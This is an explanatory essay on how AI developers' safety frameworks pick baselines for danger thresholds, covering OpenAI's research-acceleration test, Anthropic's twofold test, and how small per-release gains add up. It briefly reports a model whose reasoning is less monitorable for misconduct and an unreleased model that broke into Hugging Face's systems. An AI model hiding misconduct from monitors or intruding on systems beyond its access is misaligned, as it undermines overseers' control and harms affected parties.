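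A model can reach Critical in two ways. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the company must halt further development.

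*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the lagging indicator as impossible to measure. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to tell whether two improvements are equal, or said how many months "several" means. The post also argues that the threshold would take effect very late. If "several" means six months, roughly three years' worth of progress would happen first, including two and a half years' worth from six months at five times the old speed. The criticism about lateness doesn't apply to the leading indicator, which has no such waiting period, but recognising a superhuman researcher also takes judgement.

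Naming a year matters even more for speed than for biology. Suppose research speeds up by 60% every year:

| Year | Speed compared with 2024 | Speed compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2026 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 2027 | 4.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2028 | 6.6 times | 1.6 times |

Research passes twice its 2024 speed in 2026 and five times its 2024 speed in 2028. Under a rule that compared each year with the one before, it would never reach even a twofold threshold, although it kept speeding up.

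### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic used a twofold acceleration as its threshold, while OpenAI used a fivefold one. At twice the old speed, six months of research produces only one year's worth of progress, so Anthropic's threshold would be reached much sooner if both companies measured speed the same way.

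In its July 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research. The company judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that the model did not meet the threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Attributing acceleration to AI is harder than measuring speed alone, because a company can also progress faster by buying more chips or hiring more people.

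Suppose a company's research runs at twice its old speed, and the extra chips and staff would have raised it to 1.5 times without any help from AI. If the two effects multiply, then

$$\text{acceleration due to AI} = \frac{\text{total acceleration}}{\text{acceleration from other causes}} = \frac{2}{1.5} \approx 1.33$$

AI would have increased the speed by a third, well short of doubling it. The 1.5 is hard to estimate because nobody has observed the company growing without AI. The company could randomly assign some projects to researchers who work without AI for a time. But these researchers may be out of practice at working that way, and they may now choose projects that are feasible only with AI. The comparison would then make AI look more helpful than it would have been to researchers with their old habits and projects.

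METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate's interval includes values on both sides of a twofold threshold, which shows how close such a decision can be. The estimate also measures acceleration from all causes, so even a value clearly above 2 would not show that AI had caused a doubling.

### Five small steps past a fixed limit

The strongest reason to keep an old year as the baseline is that small increases add up. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure using 2021 tools, and a company tests five successive models:

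| Tools | Novices who finish | Gain over 2021 | Gain over the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 5% | | |
| Release 1 | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Release 2 | 10% | 5 points | 3 points |
| Release 3 | 12% | 7 points | 2 points |
| Release 4 | 15% | 10 points | 3 points |
| Release 5 | 18% | 13 points | 3 points |

A fixed rule that requires safeguards at a gain of 12 points over 2021 takes effect at release 5. A rule that requires them only when a release gains at least 5 points over its predecessor never takes effect, and would allow another 100 in every 1,000 novices to succeed after three or four more releases. The second rule has the shifting baseline problem that Pauly described in fisheries.

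The fixed comparison is also more reliable. With 77 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between releases 4 and 5 is about 6 points, so a 3-point gain would be too small to distinguish from chance. The 13-point gain over 2021 is more than two and a half times its standard error. A company that ran only the release-to-release comparisons could truthfully report five times that it had found no significant increase.

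Anthropic's safety reports compare new models with recent ones. The May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not push capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. The June report on Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same conclusion and rated the model's alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions) as very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, reasoning that Claude Fable 5 had posed very low risk and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties.

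This reasoning saves work and is sound if the assessment of Fable 5 was correct. If that assessment was too optimistic, the assessment of Opus 5 repeats the error. Several releases in a row can also be described as "very low, though higher", so somebody has to check occasionally whether the latest model would still count as very low by the standard applied to the first.

Readers can't reliably measure how much AI systems have changed since a baseline year by adding up the changes from one published report to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better aligned but less monitorable, meaning its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. As in its GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI warns against comparing its new safety scores with those in earlier reports. To find out how far monitorability has fallen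 over several generations, OpenAI would have to run an older model and Astra on the same tests.

### What one more release adds

A fixed baseline can also lead to poor decisions. Suppose anyone can already download release 5, with which 18% of novices finish the procedure, and another company is about to offer a chatbot with the same success rate. That rate is 13 points above the 2021 baseline but no higher than what an attacker can achieve today. Blocking the chatbot would inconvenience legitimate biologists and barely slow an attacker, who could use release 5 instead. For a decision about this one product, a comparison with currently available tools is more informative.

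Comparing a model with those already available has its own weakness, because the result depends on the order of release. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week and no such model is available yet, whichever is released first adds the full 13 points and the other adds none. Each company could excuse its release by pointing to the other. "Already available" also covers different situations. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a competitor can still improve the safeguards on a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

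OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is High. A separate clause on marginal risk, which the LessWrong post calls an "escape hatch", lets the company reduce the required safeguards if a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

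The public announcement would let outsiders challenge the decision, but the conditions do not prevent a gradual decline. If one competitor releases a weakly protected model and a later one protects its model even less, OpenAI could lower its safeguards twice and still be more careful than the competitor each time. Each reduction might add little to a risk that others had already raised. Limiting the total reduction from the original level would fix this.

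### Keeping the rule as well as the year

A baseline year in a safety rule matters only while the company keeps the rule. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it still used the framework's thresholds and classed the model as Critical.

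Revising such rules is reasonable, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. But a revision can make new ratings impossible to compare with old ones. If a new version replaced "2021" with "2026", a model could drop from High to below High without becoming less useful to an attacker. The company could prevent confusion by assessing a few models under both versions and publishing both results side by side, as NAEP did when it changed its reading test.

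OpenAI has also proposed a baseline that is designed to move. *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and says these limits could change as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. The comparison with people makes sense if the aim is to keep AI within human control. But OpenAI would need to specify whether "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI tools. If it does, better AI raises the human level and the limit rises with it, much as updating the norm group for an IQ test removes the gains since the last edition from the scores. Measuring people without AI would avoid this, but it brings back the problem of finding a control group.

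### Choosing a baseline for a decision

A fixed baseline year suits decisions about whether an ability is dangerous enough to require safeguards and whether AI has made research much faster, because both depend on the total change since that year, however many releases produced it. The baseline becomes less useful once every new model passes the threshold, because it no longer separates a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology makes that distinction by describing an ability, such as helping an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, with no reference year.

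Comparing a product with what is available now suits decisions about that product alone, such as whether withholding it would keep a dangerous ability from anyone, or whether customers should switch to it from an older model. It is also the quickest way to notice that the latest update made something worse.

OpenAI's rule for reviewing models already in use falls between the two. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and one ground for not updating it is that a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. Because the comparison is with the last update rather than the last review, small changes add up until they are material. This works only if OpenAI keeps the test results behind the old report and can still repeat those tests.
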